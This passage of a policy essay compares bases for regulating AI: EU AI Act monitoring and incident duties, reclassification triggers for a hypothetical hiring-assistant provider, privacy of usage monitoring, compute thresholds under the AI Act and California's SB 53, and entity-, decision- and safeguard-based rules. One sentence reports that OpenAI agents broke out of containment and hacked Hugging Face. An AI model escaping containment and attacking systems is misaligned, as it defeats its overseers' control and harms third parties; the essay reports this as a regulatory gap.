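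Complaints can reveal uses that the provider didn't look for. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI faced seven lawsuits in California in 2025 alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological harm. The company maintains that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional legal or medical advice". The suits are evidence that people brought serious mental health problems to ChatGPT, whether or not it caused the harm. Hiring will produce fewer complaints than health, because rejected applicants rarely know which software the employer used. A month without complaints about Fernhill's product is therefore very weak evidence that nobody is using it to rank applicants.

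The AI Act makes some of this monitoring compulsory. Article 72 requires providers to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether the system still complies. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and give the provider the information it needs for its own monitoring. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use.

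Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to a market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so a discriminatory ranking could qualify, though the employer would have to notice the discrimination first.

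All of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Fernhill would have to monitor its ranker, which is already known to be for hiring, but not the document assistant, which customers might be starting to use for hiring. An employer that screens CVs with the assistant has no duty under Article 26 to tell Fernhill, because the assistant isn't classified as high-risk. The law therefore requires the least monitoring of the products for which evidence of a change of use would be most informative. The Commission could reduce this gap by asking providers that rely on an exclusion to check occasionally whether customers comply with it.

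### What should trigger reclassification

The Act doesn't set a percentage of unintended use at which a product changes category, and usage alone can't change a product's intended purpose. Schnurr asks for guidance on assistants that gradually come to support high-risk work through everyday staff use, without anyone deciding that they should.

A single percentage would work badly as a trigger. For Fernhill, 0.5% of conversations is 100 a month, but for an assistant with a billion conversations a month it is five million. The share helps show what a product is mainly for, but how much harm the product could do depends on the number of people affected and the severity of mistakes. A trigger of 0.1% would also mostly detect the classifier's errors, because a corrected estimate can easily be off by several tenths of a percentage point.

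It makes more sense for a number to trigger a review, in which someone examines who is using the product this way and why. Fernhill might review its assistant if the corrected share passes 1%, or if any one account compares applicants more than 20 times in a month. For advice on chest pain, it should act on a single credible report. The review's findings should determine what happens next.

| Finding | Who should act first | Response |
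|---|---|---|
| Occasional comparisons by many customers | Fernhill | Improve the refusals and instructions, and keep the classification |
| One employer scores all its applicants | The employer | Stop, or take on a provider's duties under Article 25 |
| Ranking keeps growing despite warnings | Fernhill | Close the accounts, or reclassify the product and comply |
| Fernhill adds features for recruiters | Fernhill | Reclassify before release |
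| Someone suffers serious harm | Fernhill and the customer | Suspend the function and inform the authority |
| Many wrappers on one model show the same use | The model's developer | Warn the wrappers' makers and give the authority totals |

In the third row, the law is less clear than the recommended response. If Fernhill states its exclusion clearly and enforces it, even widespread ranking is misuse. If Fernhill sees that ranking is growing, keeps collecting the subscriptions and does nothing, an authority could reasonably doubt that it ever meant the exclusion seriously. Market surveillance authorities should step in at that point, or earlier if Fernhill refuses to carry out a review.

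Slow change needs a different check because it may not look unusual in any single month. For systems that are already high-risk, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic reassessment of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Comparing the document assistant's current uses each year with those recorded at release would serve the same purpose. Schnurr cautions that such reassessments add to the compliance burden, but the yearly comparison might take a firm of Fernhill's size a day.

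Triggers based on measured use also discourage firms from monitoring, because a firm can avoid finding new uses by not looking for them. US device law partly addresses this by limiting when a maker's knowledge of other uses proves its intent. European authorities could announce that they will not hold monitoring results against a provider that acts on them within a set period, such as 60 days. They should not protect a provider that could easily have checked and chose not to.

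### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and an employer's uploads contain the personal data of applicants who never agreed to the upload or the monitoring. Monitoring could discourage people from asking for help they need. A provider that starts by counting uploaded CVs could later use the same system to profile its customers. Removing names only partly protects privacy. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines how language models can predict demographic traits from anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

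The main reply to privacy concerns is that monitoring a product requires only totals, not data about individual users. Before Anthropic released the data from its pilot, it gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

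This test is reassuring about published summaries, but it addresses only part of the objection. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider working from published data and expressly excludes the company's own handling of conversations, so the test doesn't reassure users who worry about what the provider does with its logs.

Privacy protections can also hide the use that monitoring is meant to find. OpenAI's 2025 study reported results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. With the same minimum, Fernhill would miss two employers ranking thousands of applicants. If it lowered the minimum to two, the summary would come close to identifying the employers.

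Fernhill can avoid much of this conflict by separating counting from investigation. A classifier can label each request as it arrives, add one to that label's monthly total and store nothing else, which might work even for customers whose contracts forbid keeping requests. Fernhill would look at an individual account only after a specific warning sign, under a rule its customers had seen in advance, and would normally ask the customer for an explanation before opening any conversation. An employer that used the assistant only for invoices would lose very little privacy. The applicants' CVs are already in the system whether or not anyone monitors it, and monitoring would make it more likely that someone notices how an employer is using them.

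## Choosing a basis for regulation other than intended use

A declared purpose can be false at release or out of date a year later, so a lawmaker might want to base regulation on something more stable. The main alternatives are the model, the company that develops it, the decision someone makes with it, and the safeguards around it.

Three cases help in comparing the possible bases for regulation. The first is Fernhill's applicant ranker, which consists of a few instructions added to another company's model. The second is a powerful general assistant from a large developer that genuinely excludes hiring from the assistant's intended uses. In the third, an employer's recruiters paste CVs into that assistant through their personal accounts and interview the applicants it ranks highest. Their managers have neither approved nor forbidden this.

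### Capability and training compute

Some dangers depend little on a product's intended use. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it matters little whether the person reaches it through a chemistry tutor or an office assistant. The model's developer can test for that ability once, before thousands of products are built on the model.

A rule based on a model's dangerous abilities is hard to write. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A law that applied only after someone had demonstrated a danger would also do little to produce the evidence needed to demonstrate it.

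Legislators have therefore used training compute as a proxy. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes a good case for this. Among models of the same type, compute correlates strongly with capability, and it is fairly easy to define and measure. A high threshold also spares small developers, because training a model above it costs at least tens of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can track the chips and energy that large training runs need and can roughly predict what a run will produce, so duties can begin before the model exists.

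The AI Act reserves its strictest model duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of business users. Developers in this tier must test their models for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

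California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Developers of models above it, called "frontier models", must publish information about each one on release and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's supporters raised the revenue figure from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns.

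The model in the earlier fine-tuning example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, falls below both thresholds. At the same size, it would need about 24 trillion tokens to cross the EU's threshold and about 240 trillion to cross California's.

### The thresholds and the models of 2026

Lawmakers can now check these numbers against a statement from Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations. These models included some that advanced the frontier. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, so these models stay under 10²⁶ even by California's broader count.

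California's definition of a frontier model therefore excludes most of a leading developer's releases in 2026. Anthropic is probably still covered as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. However, the duty to publish information on release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could have to publish a report on one model but not on a nearly as capable model trained with less compute.

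The EU threshold does better because it is ten times lower and the Commission can go below it. But Kaplan's statement does not show how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds, and better training methods could eventually allow equally capable models to fall below both. Suppose a model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and developers cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year. An equivalent model would fall below California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after three. Lowering the thresholds to cover such models would also cover older, weaker ones that used the same compute less efficiently.

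Ball and Ramakrishnan described a problem with training-compute thresholds in 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It relied on reinforcement learning and on extra computing while it answered, which no training threshold counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also asked whether a developer should count failed training runs twice, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release. A regulator can answer such questions, but each answer gives developers another way to stay just below the threshold.

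Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. A regulator who can inspect a developer's records may find compute easy to verify, but outsiders have evidently been poor at estimating it.

One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it, with other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute count does not. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

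*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, considers fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The report proposes also considering a model's abilities, who has access to it, where people deploy it and how it behaves in adversarial tests. A workable law could use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do.

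Training compute and test results don't help with regulating hiring tools. They are the same for Fernhill's summariser and its ranker, which run on the same model, and even a modest model can rank CVs.

### The company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company might be covered once its total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a threshold. In 2025 they counted five to ten such companies in the United States, few enough for a regulator to know each one well. American regulators already supervise financial firms and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change quickly.

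Rules for the whole company can also cover things that rules for a finished model would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are how a developer protects its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. Kaplan's article gives their argument some support. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though most of Anthropic's released models used less than the California threshold. A company's total spending would include the experiments that made those models cheaper to train.

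The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) discloses that Ball has since joined OpenAI. The proposal would cover OpenAI, which has less reason to welcome it than a small developer does.

The main objection is that a small company may build something dangerous. In SB 53's findings (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that California may then need another law. If a leading developer can advance the frontier with under 10²⁶ operations, smaller companies' models may pose that risk sooner than the legislature expected.

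Size is also harder to define than it sounds. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion raised for AI development, annual research spending or AI revenue above $500 million, 500 AI employees and the 10²⁶ threshold. The valuation test applies only if AI is a "substantial portion" of the company's value or operations, so whether it covers a large retailer or bank is open to dispute. The initiative has a separate requirement about frontier capabilities, so it doesn't rely on size alone.

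Regulators who choose the right companies to cover must still decide what those companies have to do. OpenAI is clearly a large developer, but after its agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that the three leading developers have all retreated from or worked around their own commitments.

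An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses a self-regulatory body that could write stricter rules binding every frontier developer, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. This would bring in technical knowledge that governments lack, and the Cato Institute agrees that existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. Critics expect the body to be captured by industry or to stifle it. The essay's answer is to design the body's governance carefully, but capture seems a serious danger because the body would have so few members, each knowing more than the supervising agency.

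Ball and Ramakrishnan don't offer their proposal as a rule for narrow products, such as software that processes insurance claims. The proposal covers neither Fernhill's ranker nor the employer.

### The decision and its effect

An applicant who loses an interview because of an unfair ranking is harmed equally whether the ranking came from Fernhill's product, a general assistant or a spreadsheet. A law about decisions can apply to what the employer did, regardless of the tool. Discrimination law already works this way, so employers can't avoid it by buying software with a different label.

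EU data protection law also limits decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A job applicant could make a similar argument about a ranking that a recruiter follows without much thought.

These rules apply to the unofficial use that product law misses, but usually only after someone has been harmed and found out about it. Small numbers make the harm hard to prove. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews ten of the men and six of the women. The women's interview rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% threshold that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a warning sign of discrimination. Yet chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

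If 50 of Fernhill's customers had the same result, chance would be a very poor explanation. The seller of a ranker may therefore be able to detect discrimination that none of its customers can see, which is a good reason not to leave all the duties with employers.

For catastrophic harm, waiting for the effect makes little sense. A court cannot undo a pandemic, and few developers could pay for one.

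### The safeguards

A lawmaker could instead base regulation on what a seller has done to prevent harm. An inspector can test a filter or an emergency shutdown without proving what the seller intended, and relabelling the product doesn't change the result. The EU's ban on intimate-image systems already works partly like this.

California may go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends state standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature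 from January to implement these recommendations.

The difficulty is deciding which safeguards are adequate. A ranking tool needs tests for bias and a way to correct a wrong score. A symptom checker needs to send people with chest pain to a doctor, and a powerful general assistant needs to refuse help with weapons. A single list of safeguards for all three would be vague or very expensive. If a rule for "all AI companies" covers Fernhill, even its document summariser might need independent testing, with little benefit to anyone.

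Technical standards also take time to write. The European Parliament's research service reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems. By late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A lawmaker who wants to regulate safeguards still needs another criterion, such as use or tested capability, to decide which safeguards a product needs.

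### The case for keeping intended use

Intended use works fairly well as a basis for regulating ordinary products. Fernhill knows that its ranker will score job applicants, so it can test the product on realistic CVs and tell employers where it fails. To do the same, the model's developer would have to imagine every job, country and kind of applicant. Fernhill also doesn't have to run hiring tests on its summariser, because the summariser isn't intended for hiring.

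Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules about uses can be more burdensome than rules about models, because customers also have to comply and may decide not to adopt AI at all. They cite the AI Act and a Texas bill, HB 1709. The objection is persuasive when a law covers vaguely defined uses or requires paperwork from every customer. It is weaker when the law covers a short list of uses that can deprive someone of a job or a loan.

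Koonin (2026), a Hoover Institution paper, distinguishes regulating AI applications, which it describes as broadly feasible and already under way, from regulating frontier development, where enforcement is much harder to verify. Proposals to replace intended use as the basis for regulation tend to reintroduce it. For example, under the California expert report's approach, as Farella Braun + Martel describe it, a large model that a company uses only for business analytics might escape scrutiny, an exception that requires knowing how the model is used.

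### Which combinations cover all three cases

The table assumes that each rule applies alone.

| Basis | Fernhill's ranker | Powerful general assistant | Recruiters' unofficial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Covered before sale | Missed if the exclusion is genuine | Probably missed, unless the employer adopts the practice |
| Capability or compute | Missed, though the model inside may be covered | Covered for severe risks | Missed |
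| Company size | Missed | Covered if the developer is large enough | Missed |
| Decision and effect | Covered through its customers, usually after harm | Missed until someone uses it for a decision | Covered, if anyone finds out |
| Safeguards | Covered if small firms are included | Covered | Covered only if the assistant reliably refuses |

Safeguards come closest to covering everything alone, but a filter can't reliably tell a recruiter from a jobseeker.

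Dantas wants the EU to apply its rules on high-risk uses and its rules on capable models in parallel. This would cover both the ranker and the assistant, and it handles general-purpose AI better than either set of rules alone. It probably still doesn't cover the recruiters. Giving model developers more duties wouldn't help much, since the developer may never learn that anyone was using the model for hiring.

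The smallest combination of rules that covers all three cases is one on decisions and one on large developers or capable models. The first covers both employers, and the second covers the assistant. But neither would require anyone to check Fernhill's ranker before it started scoring people, so lawmakers should also keep intended use as a basis for regulation. For the assistant, company size is probably the better main trigger, combined with a power to designate a smaller developer whose model shows dangerous abilities in tests. The Commission's power to designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations is a useful precedent.

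A law can use three bases without giving everyone three sets of duties. Fernhill would be responsible for its ranker's design and testing, the large developer for severe risks from its models, and each employer for how it chooses people. A large developer that sold its own ranker would have two sets of duties, and the law could let it use the same test results for both where the duties overlap.
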